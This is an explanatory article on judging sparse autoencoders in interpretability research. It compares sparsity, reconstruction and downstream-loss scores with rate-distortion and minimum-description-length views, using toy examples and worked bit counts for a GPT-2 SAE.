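# Judging sparse dictionaries in bits: rate, distortion and description length as measures of sparse autoencoder quality

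## Sparse dictionaries, their three usual scores, and the idea of counting in bits

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each vector stands for one thing a person can name, such as Arabic script or a DNA sequence. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. They build on decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, as Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

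Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check a dictionary against one and instead rely on scores they can compute. They count how many dictionary entries are active at once, measure how closely the sum of those entries matches the original activity, and check how much worse the language model predicts text when the sum replaces that activity. These scores often rank dictionaries differently. Information theory, the mathematics of compressing and sending data, suggests a way to compare dictionaries despite this, by treating each one as a compression scheme and counting the bits it uses. It is an open question whether this combines the scores or only renames them.

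### Activations, neurons and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer produces a list of $d$ numbers, the activation vector $x$. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, $d$ is 768. In many layers each number is the output of one neuron, so the obvious way to read the vector is neuron by neuron.

Interpreting neurons one at a time mostly fails. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that mixes several concepts polysemantic, and one that stands for a single concept monosemantic.

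The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it also stored others in overlapping directions. Overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbors, but rare features are seldom active together, so the interference stays low. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the feature directions, which training picks, need not match the coordinate axes, which the architecture fixes.

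Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each predicting a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 (in natural-log units) if the neuron fires on only one feature, and about 0.7 if it fires on two. Training can therefore favor a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Either way, the feature to look for is a direction in activation space, which may involve many neurons.

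### How an SAE encodes and decodes

An SAE assumes that a few such directions, added together, nearly give back the activation vector. It has an encoder, which decides how strongly each feature is active, and a decoder, which does the adding. In the standard form:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b + W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

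Here $x$ is the original activation and $\hat{x}$ is its reconstruction. The vector $z$ has $m$ entries, where $m$ is the width of the dictionary, and $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive strength. The dictionary is the set of directions $d_i$, which are the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. The vectors $b$ and $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$ are constant offsets, which training adjusts along with the matrices.

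The word "autoencoder" can mislead here, because an ordinary autoencoder compresses its input by passing it through a layer with far fewer numbers than the input has. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, contrast this with an SAE, which can have a middle layer larger than its input but limits how many entries may be nonzero at once. They motivate this design by noting that a body of text may touch on many concepts while any one sentence touches on very few.

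Training has to enforce that restriction. The older method minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

over a large sample of activations. The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the feature strengths times a constant $\lambda$, and it pushes weak features to zero. The directions $d_i$ keep a fixed length, since otherwise the SAE could escape the penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and stretching every $d_i$ to match. A drawback is that the penalty also pulls down the strengths of features that ought to be on. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, drop it for that reason among others. Their encoder keeps only the $k$ largest entries of $z$ and sets the rest to zero, a rule known as TopK, and training then minimizes the squared error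 alone.

Neither objective measures what the network does with $x$ afterwards or whether a person can understand the features, so people need other scores in addition to the training loss.

### Three scores on one small example

Take a layer with two neurons and four equally common inputs, with these activation vectors:

$$(10, 1),\quad (10, -1),\quad (-10, 1),\quad (-10, -1)$$

The large coordinate marks whether the text is formal or informal, and the small coordinate marks whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. The network only has to predict whether the next word is "is" or "are". It gives the right verb a probability of 0.9 when the small coordinate is intact and 0.5 when that coordinate is zero.

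The first of two dictionaries, Coarse, contains only the directions $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. It needs both because feature strengths cannot be negative. It turns $(10,1)$ into $(10,0)$. The second, Full, also contains $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, but its encoder wrongly subtracts 2 from the strength of the formality features, so it turns $(10,1)$ into $(8,1)$.

**L0** is the average number of active features per input. It is 1 for Coarse and 2 for Full, and lower is supposed to be better.

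**Variance explained** compares the squared error with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

In the example, the mean is zero and the denominator is $100 + 1 = 101$. Coarse has a squared error of 1 on every input, so it explains $1 - 1/101$, or 99.0%. Full has a squared error of 4 and explains 96.0%. Definitions vary slightly. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) puts the variance of the error in the numerator, so a reconstruction that is off by the same vector on every input would still get a perfect score. The two versions agree here because the errors average to zero.

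**Downstream loss** is the rise in the network's prediction loss when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$ and the rest of the network runs as usual. Prediction loss, or cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigned to the actual next token. Prediction loss is $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.15$ bits with the original activations and $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit with Coarse, a rise of 0.85 bits. With Full, it does not rise.

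So Coarse has the better L0 and the better variance explained, and its reconstructions lack the only coordinate that the prediction depends on.

Papers often rescale downstream loss into a percentage called loss recovered. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), a perfect reconstruction gets 100% and an SAE that always outputs the zero vector gets 0%. Coarse gets 0% on this scale, since zeroing the whole activation also raises the loss by 0.85 bits. The scale tends to overrate SAEs in real networks. Gao and colleagues observe that zeroing the activations they study raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction can recover most of the loss. They prefer to measure how much compute it would take to train a language model from scratch to the loss the network has with the reconstructions in place, relative to the compute used to train the original network.

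The trouble with variance explained in this example comes from one direction that holds nearly all the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, study this situation in real language models and give the arithmetic behind it. If a direction holds a share $w$ of the variance, then

$$\text{unexplained}_{\text{total}} = w \cdot \text{unexplained}_{\text{in that direction}} + (1-w)\cdot \text{unexplained}_{\text{elsewhere}}$$

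When the SAE gets the dominant direction right, the unexplained fraction of the total variance is smaller than the unexplained fraction in the other directions by a factor of $1/(1-w)$. In the toy example, $w$ is $100/101$, so the factor is 101. Coarse explains none of the variance in the small coordinate, but this is only about 1% of the total variance.

Letting the downstream loss overrule the other scores isn't enough, as a third dictionary shows. This dictionary has one direction for each of the four inputs, and TopK with $k=1$ chooses the best match.

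| Dictionary | Width $m$ | L0 | Squared error | Variance explained | Downstream loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 2 | 1 | 1 | 99.0% | 0.85 bits |
| Full | 4 | 2 | 4 | 96.0% | 0 bits |
| Lookup | 4 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 bits |

The Lookup dictionary does at least as well as the other two on every score, but it explains nothing. It has no feature for "plural", only one for "formal and plural" and another for "informal and plural". Gao and colleagues make the same point with an extreme case, an infinitely wide SAE that could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature and reveal no structure. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, accordingly treats the curve of sparsity against reconstruction quality as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

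### Entropy, rate and distortion

None of the three scores penalizes a dictionary for being wider. A score based on compression does, at least in principle, because the receiver of a compressed message needs the dictionary to decode it, and because picking one entry from a long list takes more bits than picking one from a short list. The connection between dictionaries and compression extends beyond SAEs. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) starts from dictionary learning and then presents compression as the general principle behind it and much of deep learning.

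A bit is the answer to one yes/no question with even odds. When the odds are uneven, a good code gives short messages to common outcomes and long messages to rare ones, so that an outcome of probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. The average length is the entropy. For a variable that is on with probability $p$ and off otherwise, it is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose a feature is active on one token in a hundred. Reporting that it is on takes $-\log_2 0.01 = 6.64$ bits, and reporting that it is off takes $-\log_2 0.99 = 0.0145$ bits. The average is $0.01 \times 6.64 + 0.99 \times 0.0145 = 0.081$ bits per token. A feature active half the time takes one bit per token, about twelve times as much. This difference may help explain why sparsity and short messages tend to go together.

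No code can have an average length below the entropy, and practical codes come very close to it. In *Two bits about lossy compression*, a study of how far cosmological simulations can be compressed, Tohfa and McQuinn (2026) use a slightly different form of this fact. A coder never has the true probabilities $p$, only a model's estimates $q$, so the average code length is the average of $-\log_2 q$, and a better model of the data gives a shorter file.

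Entropy is enough for variables with a list of possible values. Activations are real numbers, and an exact real number takes infinitely many bits, so some error is unavoidable. Shannon's rate-distortion function $R(\delta)$ gives the fewest bits per input that any code can use while keeping the average error, or distortion, at or below $\delta$:

$$R(\delta) = \min_{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{error}(x,\hat{x})]\,\le\,\delta} I(x;\hat{x})$$

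The minimum runs over all rules for producing $\hat{x}$ from $x$, and $I(x;\hat{x})$, the mutual information, is the number of bits of uncertainty about $x$ that $\hat{x}$ removes. The definition does not specify how to measure error, and different measures can give different rate-distortion functions for the same data, as *A Constructive Theory of Closed-Form Rate-Distortion Functions* (2026) illustrates.

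For a single number from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, and squared error as the distortion, the answer is simple:

$$R(\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta} \quad \text{if } \delta \le \sigma^2, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

With a variance of 16 and a permitted error of 1, the rate is $\tfrac12 \log_2 16 = 2$ bits. Each further bit cuts the error to a quarter. Once the permitted error reaches the variance, the sender can send nothing and the receiver can guess the mean. The ratio $\delta/\sigma^2$ is the unexplained share of the variance, so for Gaussian data, variance explained can be converted into bits. Explaining 96% of the variance takes 2.32 bits per number, and explaining 99% takes 3.32.

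Suppose the two coordinates in the toy example were independent Gaussians with the same variances, 100 and 1. In theory, the best code gives more bits to coordinates with more variance and, as Tohfa and McQuinn explain for their own data, none to those whose variance falls below a certain level. With a total permitted squared error of 2, it would use 3.32 bits for the large coordinate and none for the small one. The optimal code for squared error therefore does what the Coarse dictionary does, so counting in bits cannot make up for a poorly chosen distortion measure.

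The actual toy data, however, consist of four equally likely points, so two bits identify each one exactly. For Gaussian data with the same variances, two bits would leave a squared error of 7.25. Gaussian data are the hardest to compress at a given variance, and any other structure can reduce the number of bits needed. We train sparse dictionaries on the assumption that activations have structure of this kind.

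$R(\delta)$ is the lowest rate that any code can achieve at distortion $\delta$, including codes that pack many inputs together and codes that no person could read. Even for Gaussian data, rounding each number to a fine grid takes about a quarter of a bit per number more than this limit. SAEs are one narrow family of codes, and the frontier researchers draw for them, which shows the lowest distortion SAEs can reach at each rate, is somewhere above the limit.

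### The two-part code

The rate covers the messages and leaves out the codebook. The minimum description length (MDL) principle brings the codebook in. *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020), a survey, dates it to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen and names a 2007 textbook by Peter Grünwald as the major reference. The idea is that any regularity in data allows a shorter description, so finding regularities and compressing are the same activity. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states the simplest version as a two-part code. Send a hypothesis $H$, then send the data $D$ with the help of that hypothesis, and choose the $H$ that minimizes

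$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where each $L$ is a length in bits. One of Grünwald's examples is a sequence of 10,000 zeros and ones in which zeros are about four times as common as ones. Under the hypothesis of a fair coin, there is almost nothing to say about $H$ and the data take 10,000 bits. Suppose the sender instead first states how many ones there are, which takes 14 bits. The entropy per symbol is then $H(0.2) = 0.72$ bits, and the total comes to about 7,230. At the other extreme, a "hypothesis" that lists the entire sequence leaves nothing to send afterwards, but its own length is 10,000 bits again. The shortest total picks out the hypothesis that captures the regularity and stops there.

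Once a hypothesis assigns probabilities, $L(D \mid H)$ follows as $-\log_2 P(D \mid H)$, but Grünwald acknowledges that nothing comparable fixes $L(H)$. The same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, and choosing an "intuitively reasonable" code makes the result somewhat arbitrary. Rissanen later moved to one-part codes to avoid this problem.

### Where the SAE scores fit

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) applies the two-part code to SAEs. The sender transmits the decoder once, then the active features for each input, and the receiver adds up the corresponding dictionary vectors to get $\hat{x}$. The description length is the number of bits for the features plus the number for the decoder. Among SAEs whose error stays within a set tolerance, the rule is to choose the one with the shortest description.

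| In an SAE | In the coding picture |
|---|---|
| Decoder, with its $m$ dictionary vectors | The hypothesis $H$; its length grows with width |
| Active features and their strengths, $z$ | The message for one input; its average length is the rate |
| L0 | The number of items in the message, which is not yet a number of bits |
| Squared error, variance explained | Distortion, measured on the activation |
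| Downstream loss | Distortion, measured on the network's predictions |
| Penalty constant $\lambda$ | The exchange rate between distortion and a stand-in for rate |

L0 and width can reasonably be treated as parts of one quantity, the description length, because both contribute to it. The two error scores are harder to fit in. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to be set on either reconstruction error or the change in prediction loss, and their framework does not specify which to use. The choice matters because Coarse meets a tolerance of 2 on squared error but fails any strict tolerance on predictions.

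The error can also be measured in bits, by sending a correction after the reconstruction. If the errors follow a Gaussian with variance $s^2$, a squared error of $e^2$ adds about $0.72\,e^2/s^2$ bits to the message. This number depends on the choice of $s^2$, and a larger $s^2$ adds fewer bits for the same error. Downstream loss is already a code length when cross-entropy is in base 2, but it measures a different message. The 0.85 bits that Coarse loses are extra bits for sending the next word of the text, while the correction bits are for sending the activation. The theory provides no rule for converting one into the other.

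The bits needed to describe the dictionary can also matter less than one might expect. Extend the toy example to ten independent concepts, each with even odds, one per dimension. A dictionary like Full, with its encoder corrected, needs 20 vectors and has 10 active at a time. A dictionary like Lookup needs 1,024 vectors but has only one active, so its L0 is ten times lower. The best code for either takes exactly 10 bits per input, since each message identifies one of 1,024 equally likely cases. The description lengths therefore differ only in the decoder, which at 8 bits per number takes 1,600 bits for Full and 81,920 for Lookup. Over a million inputs, that difference is about 0.08 bits per input. With enough data, which dictionary scores better depends almost entirely on how one chooses to code the active features.

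Bricken and colleagues first tried to judge autoencoders by a single information-based score, the total information of the autoencoder and the data. The score did not generally track how interpretable the features seemed. Runs with hundreds of active features and low reconstruction error could have less total information than much sparser runs. They went back to inspecting features by hand, alongside several cruder measurements. It is unclear from their account whether the problem was how they counted the information in features and errors, or the assumption that a short description is an interpretable one.

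## Choosing what counts as error: activations, predictions or a task

Counting the bits an SAE needs requires first deciding which errors matter. The Coarse dictionary in the toy example explains 99% of the variance, but with its reconstructions the network can't predict whether "is" or "are" comes next. Whether it is a good code depends on the distortion $\delta$, which can measure the distance between activations, the change in the network's predictions, or the damage to a particular task. Researchers have tried all three, and the same SAE can do well on one and badly on another.

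### Squared error on activations

Squared error is popular partly because it takes little compute. It needs only a stored activation and its reconstruction, so researchers can run the language model once, save the activations, shuffle them and train many SAEs on the same data. Training on predictions means running the rest of the network at every step. Karvonen (2025) estimates in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that for six SAEs on a middle layer, this could multiply the compute spent on collecting activations by up to 48.

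Squared error also requires no assumption about what the activations are for. An error of a given length counts the same in every direction, which is a reasonable default when the behavior to be studied isn't yet known. Squared error often tracks the damage to predictions as well. Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between squared error and downstream loss when they held L0 fixed and varied only the width. But at the same squared error, their TopK SAEs had a lower downstream loss than SAEs with other activation functions. So squared error seems safer for comparing sizes of one kind of SAE than for comparing different kinds.

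The objection to weighting errors equally in all directions is that each direction then matters in proportion to its variance. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) argue that an SAE trained this way may devote much of its limited capacity to patterns in the dataset that the network hardly uses.

### Change in the network's predictions

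There are two common ways to measure the change in predictions. One is downstream loss, the rise in cross-entropy. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original predictions $p$ and the predictions $q$ that the network makes from the reconstruction:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log_2\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$. Downstream loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, while KL divergence compares the whole distribution.

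In the toy example, where the right verb always follows, Coarse has a downstream loss of 0.85 bits but a KL divergence of only 0.53 bits. The two measures would agree if the network were well calibrated, so that the verb it favored appeared nine times in ten. If another reconstruction raises the probability of the right verb from 0.9 to 0.99, the loss falls by 0.14 bits, so the reconstruction scores better than the original. The KL divergence is 0.21 bits, because the predictions have changed. KL divergence is the better choice for explaining what the network does, including its mistakes.

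This can happen in real models. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, choosing for each token the layer that most influenced the prediction. With 64 active features, the reconstructions lowered the prediction loss by 0.20, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10. They attribute the gain to the SAE filtering out parts of the activation that don't help the prediction. This result calls for some caution because their method uses the true next token to choose the layer, even at evaluation. The activation itself depends only on the preceding text, as they point out, but the choice of layer can still carry some information about that token.

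### Loss recovered

The formula for loss recovered, the percentage version of downstream loss, shows why it tends to overrate SAEs:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

$L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the network's loss with the reconstructions in place, and $L_{\text{ablated}}$ is its loss when zeros replace the activations. Suppose the original loss is 3.2 (in natural-log units), the loss with the SAE is 3.3, and the ablated loss is 10. Loss recovered is then $1 - 0.1/6.8$, or 98.5%.

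That score is high mostly because the ablated loss is 10. If ablation raised the loss only to 4, the same SAE would score 87.5%. The ablated loss depends heavily on where the SAE sits. Zeroing the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, severely damages the network, while zeroing the output of one attention layer does much less harm. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) warns that residual-stream SAEs can therefore score higher even when they do more damage, and recommends reporting the raw losses as well. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which released a large set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, used the raw rise in loss as its main measure of fidelity and unexplained variance as a secondary one.

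A raw rise of 0.1 in loss is still hard to interpret. Language models improve slowly with compute, so a small difference in loss can represent a lot of training. If loss were proportional to compute to the power $-0.05$, a model with a loss of 3.3 would need only 54% of the compute of a model with a loss of 3.2. In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied their compute measure to an SAE with 16 million features. When the SAE was inserted into GPT-4, its loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Converting loss to compute requires a scaling curve from similar models, which many researchers don't have.

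Loss recovered is still used, though it may no longer distinguish between good SAEs. In *C$^{2}$R* (2026), which evaluates a training method meant to reduce feature splitting, all but one type of SAE reached full recovery at every sparsity level tested.

### Training for predictions end to end

If the goal is to preserve predictions, an SAE can be trained for that directly. To train what they call end-to-end SAEs, Braun and colleagues put the reconstruction into the network, run the remaining layers with their weights frozen, and minimize the KL divergence plus a sparsity penalty. This objective doesn't require $\hat{x}$ to resemble $x$.

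They compared these with ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small. At equal L0, the end-to-end SAEs raised the loss by less than 45% as much as the ordinary ones did. The table shows three of their SAEs from the same layer, chosen to have similar downstream loss. A feature counts as live if it was active at least once over 500,000 tokens.

| Training objective, besides sparsity | L0 | Live features | Rise in loss |
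|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and squared error at later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The ordinary SAE is clearly the worst on L0 and downstream loss. But the SAE trained on KL divergence alone has much larger squared errors, both at its own layer and at later ones. The network reaches similar predictions through different activations, and possibly through different computations. Retraining this SAE from another random start also gives quite different features, so many dictionaries seem to produce the same outputs. That is a serious problem if the aim is to find the features the network uses.

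The version in the bottom row addresses this by adding the squared error at all later layers to the objective, which keeps the activations after the SAE roughly as they were in the original network. This restored consistency between random starts and kept most of the gain in L0. In an automated test, its features were at least as interpretable as those of the ordinary SAE. Training end-to-end SAEs took 2 to 3.5 times as long as training ordinary ones.

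*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) measures how KL divergence changes as GPT-2's activations move along the direction of an SAE's reconstruction error. For ordinary SAEs, the divergence grew much as it did for a baseline of random directions. For end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low up to a distance of about 50 and then rose sharply. Training on predictions appears to push errors into directions that have little effect on the network's output until the errors exceed a certain size.

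Karvonen's results suggest that the two objectives may favor more similar features than these comparisons imply. Karvonen trained SAEs on squared error and switched to a mix of KL divergence and squared error for only the last 25 million tokens. This cut the rise in loss by 20–50% and usually matched or beat full end-to-end training, though it did worse with only 20 active features. Other small corrections gave similar gains, and combining them added little. Ordinary SAEs therefore probably share a simple error that is easy to remove without learning a new dictionary. Despite the lower loss, the features scored better on some tests in Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench and worse on others.

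### Whether named information survives

Average prediction loss covers everything the network does with text, most of which a given researcher isn't studying. Someone who wants to know whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as plural may care only whether $\hat{x}$ preserves that information. A standard check is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates fitted to predict a label.

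Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, proves that squared error and L0 together don't determine which readouts survive. ("Decoder" here means the readout, not the half of the SAE that adds up features.) Let $X$ be a matrix with one activation per row, and let $y$ be a list of $n$ labels. Ridge regression fits a readout while penalizing large weights, and its predictions are

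$$\hat{y} = K_X\,y, \qquad K_X = X\,(X^\top X + n\rho I)^{-1}X^\top$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. Deshpande fits one readout to the original activations and another to the reconstructions. The distortion for the label $y$ is the squared difference between their predictions, $\lVert K_X y - K_{\hat X} y\rVert^2$.

Two inputs in two dimensions are enough for the proof. Let the activations be $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with $\rho = 0.5$. Reconstruction A stretches the first to $(1.5,0)$, and reconstruction B stretches the second to $(0,1.5)$; each leaves the other input unchanged. Both use one active feature per input and have a total squared error of 0.25. Because of the penalty, an input of length $t$ whose label is 1 gets a prediction of $t^2/(t^2+1)$. Suppose the label is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. On the first input, the readouts from the original activations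 and from B both predict 0.5, while the readout from A predicts 0.69, a distortion of 0.037. With the labels swapped, A has no distortion and B has 0.037.

The stretching in this example loses no information, because a new readout could undo it exactly if there were no ridge penalty. In a simpler case that doesn't depend on the penalty, two coordinates have equal variance. A dictionary that keeps only the first has the same error and L0 as one that keeps only the second, but the two dictionaries preserve different concepts.

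Readout distortion also reduces the advantage of high-variance directions. In the earlier toy data, with variances of 100 and 1, leaving out formality adds 100 times as much squared error as leaving out singular versus plural. With $\rho = 1$, the two omissions add 0.98 and 0.25 to the readout distortion, a ratio of about four. Leaving out formality is still worse, and Deshpande proves that the order stays the same in general if all labels count equally and the only limit on the reconstruction is how many independent directions it uses. To keep the low-variance coordinate instead, the user has to specify that its label matters more, by giving it about four times the weight. In an experiment on synthetic sparse data, specifying a family of tasks in this way reduced the median distortion on those tasks by 25.3%, with no sign of worse reconstruction.

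Readout distortion can't fully replace squared error. If every activation is rotated in the same way, refitting the readout can compensate for the rotation, so the distortion is zero. But the rest of the network has fixed weights and wouldn't work properly on the rotated activations. Deshpande therefore trains on a mixture of squared error and readout distortion.

On GPT-2 small, Deshpande trained three pairs of SAEs with 16,384 features and about 32 active at a time. The two SAEs in each pair had the same starting point and data, but only one used the readout term, with all labels weighted equally. The term lowered readout distortion by 10.6–11.4%, and squared error was also very slightly lower. The SAE with the term did clearly better on about two-thirds of random labels, while the ordinary one did better on about 9%. Random labels aren't concepts, so this result doesn't show which meaningful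 information the SAE kept.

The gain carried over only slightly to other tests. With the new SAE in place, KL divergence on ordinary text was 1–3% lower. But GPT-2 got worse at indirect object identification, a standard test in which a model completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Its accuracy was 0.88 to 2.39 percentage points lower than with the ordinary SAE. The features did not become cleaner either. In one pair of SAEs trained on another model, Pythia-160M, classifiers restricted to five features did slightly worse at recognizing 60 families of concepts when they used the new SAE. The main result covers a single layer of one small model, but even there, the size and direction of the change depended on whether it was measured by readouts, predictions on ordinary text or one specific behavior.

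### Setting a tolerance from tasks

A task can also determine how much squared error to allow. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) did this for the vision model DINOv3 in *Structuring Sparsity*. They rounded its activations more and more coarsely and passed them to linear readouts for three tasks, without refitting the readouts. At each level of rounding, they recorded how well the readouts performed and how much of the variance the rounded activations still explained ($R^2$).

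Image classification and segmentation, which divides an image into regions, were essentially unaffected down to an $R^2$ of about 0.8. Depth estimation needed about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. The permitted distortion $\delta$ is therefore 20% of the variance for classification and segmentation and 10% for depth. Fel and colleagues use the 20% level for their main comparison of dictionaries in bits. For Gaussian data, halving the permitted squared error to 10% requires up to half a bit more per number, or up to 384 more bits for a vector of 768 numbers like theirs.

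This is a sensible way to avoid choosing an arbitrary tolerance, but it assumes that rounding and sparse coding do the same kind of harm at the same $R^2$. Rounding spreads small errors over many directions, whereas an SAE can leave out a whole concept. Coarse has an $R^2$ of 0.99 and would pass either threshold. It would be safer to use rounding to propose a tolerance and then run the same tasks on the SAE's reconstructions.

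The tolerance also depends on which tasks are chosen. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested whether SAEs could be trained with less precise arithmetic to save compute. The lower precision barely affected results on 113 classification tasks and a test of editing specific attributes, but it increased reconstruction error on rare tokens with unusually large activations. Someone who cares about rare events, as in some safety work, would need to include tasks that test for them from the start.

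### Adding prediction loss to the bits for activations

Prediction loss and the rate can both be measured in bits, but they are the lengths of different messages, one encoding the next token and the other encoding the activation. This is an objection to adding them into a single score, even though doing so would remove the need to choose a tolerance.

One can try to combine these into one message by sending the features first and then the next token. But if the receiver has the network and the preceding text, it can compute the exact activations, so sending the features wastes bits.

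Suppose the receiver has to rely on the features instead. In the loss-recovered example, going from zeroed to original activations lowers the loss from 10 to 3.2 nats, which saves 9.8 bits per token. An SAE with 32 of its 16,384 features active needs about 330 bits just to identify them, if all combinations are equally likely. Minimizing the plain sum would therefore favor sending no features, which may be right for compressing text but is useless for understanding activations.

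A weighted sum avoids this result:

$$\text{rate} + \beta \times \text{downstream loss}$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of bits of feature code worth adding to reduce prediction loss by one bit, and the user has to choose it. Combining two measures of distortion requires a similar choice. Karvonen found that squared error and KL divergence differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model, the layer and the scaling of the activations, and rescaled the KL term on every batch so that the two counted equally. That works well for training, but a weight that changes with every batch can't be used to rank finished dictionaries.

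Bits that describe the same activation can be added without a weighting factor. Fel and colleagues add the bits for correcting the reconstruction to the bits for the features. Prediction loss fits more naturally as a limit, where one compares the rates of SAEs that raise the loss by no more than, say, 0.1.

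## Counting the bits in a feature code

Once the error measure and tolerance are set, the next step is to calculate the rate. There are several ways to count the bits, and their totals for the same SAE can differ by hundreds of bits.

### From a number of features to a number of bits

The simplest option is to use L0, the number of active features, as the rate. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) does this and leaves out the SAE's parameters, on the grounds that they are shared infrastructure. L0 is a reasonable stand-in for bits when all the SAEs have the same width. It fails across widths because the code has to identify which features are active, and identifying one of $m$ features takes $\log_2 m$ bits. That is 12 bits for a dictionary of 4,096 features and 24 bits for one of 16 million. The infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues describe has an L0 of 1,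 but identifying its one active feature would take infinitely many bits.

The receiver also needs the strength of each active feature. If a strength takes $B$ bits, the message takes

$$k\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues apply this formula to an open-source SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with $k = 65$ and $m = 25{,}000$. They assume $B = 7$, which is an 8-bit number without its sign, since strengths are never negative. Naming a feature takes 14.6 bits, so the total is $65 \times 21.6$, or 1,405 bits per token.

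They call this an upper bound, and one source of waste is easy to remove. The formula pays for an ordered list, but the decoder adds up the features, so their order makes no difference. There are $65!$ ways to order 65 features, and $\log_2 65!$ is about 302 bits. Without the order, the count is

$$\log_2\binom{m}{k} + kB$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ features out of $m$. The GPT-2 example now takes about 1,103 bits, of which 648 say which features are active and 455 give their strengths.

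This count is older than SAEs. Ramirez and Sapiro (2011) used it for image patches in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*. They added $\log_2 m$ bits to state how many entries were active, because the number varied between patches, and one bit for the sign of each coefficient. A TopK SAE with non-negative strengths doesn't need these extra bits.

The unordered count still treats every set of 65 features as equally likely, though in practice some features are much more common than others. To take advantage of this, Ayonrinde and colleagues round the strengths, measure how often each feature takes each rounded value (including zero), and add up the entropies. If feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and $V_i$ is its rounded strength when active, the sum is

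$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[\,H(p_i) + p_i\,H(V_i)\,\big]$$

If all 25,000 features were equally common and all 128 possible strengths equally likely, this would come to 1,107 bits. That is slightly more than the unordered count, because this code also allows the number of active features to vary.

The saving comes from uneven frequencies. If a tenth of the features account for nine-tenths of the activity, identifying the active features takes 486 bits instead of 652. Suppose also that activation strengths follow an exponential distribution, so weak activations are common and strong ones rare, and that the 128 levels reach up to ten times the mean. Each strength then takes 5.1 bits on average instead of 7.

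| Way of counting | GPT-2 example |
|---|---|
| L0 | 65 features |
| Ordered list | 1,405 bits |
| Unordered set | 1,103 bits |
| Sum of entropies, everything equally likely | 1,107 bits |
| Sum of entropies, with the uneven frequencies supposed above | 819 bits |

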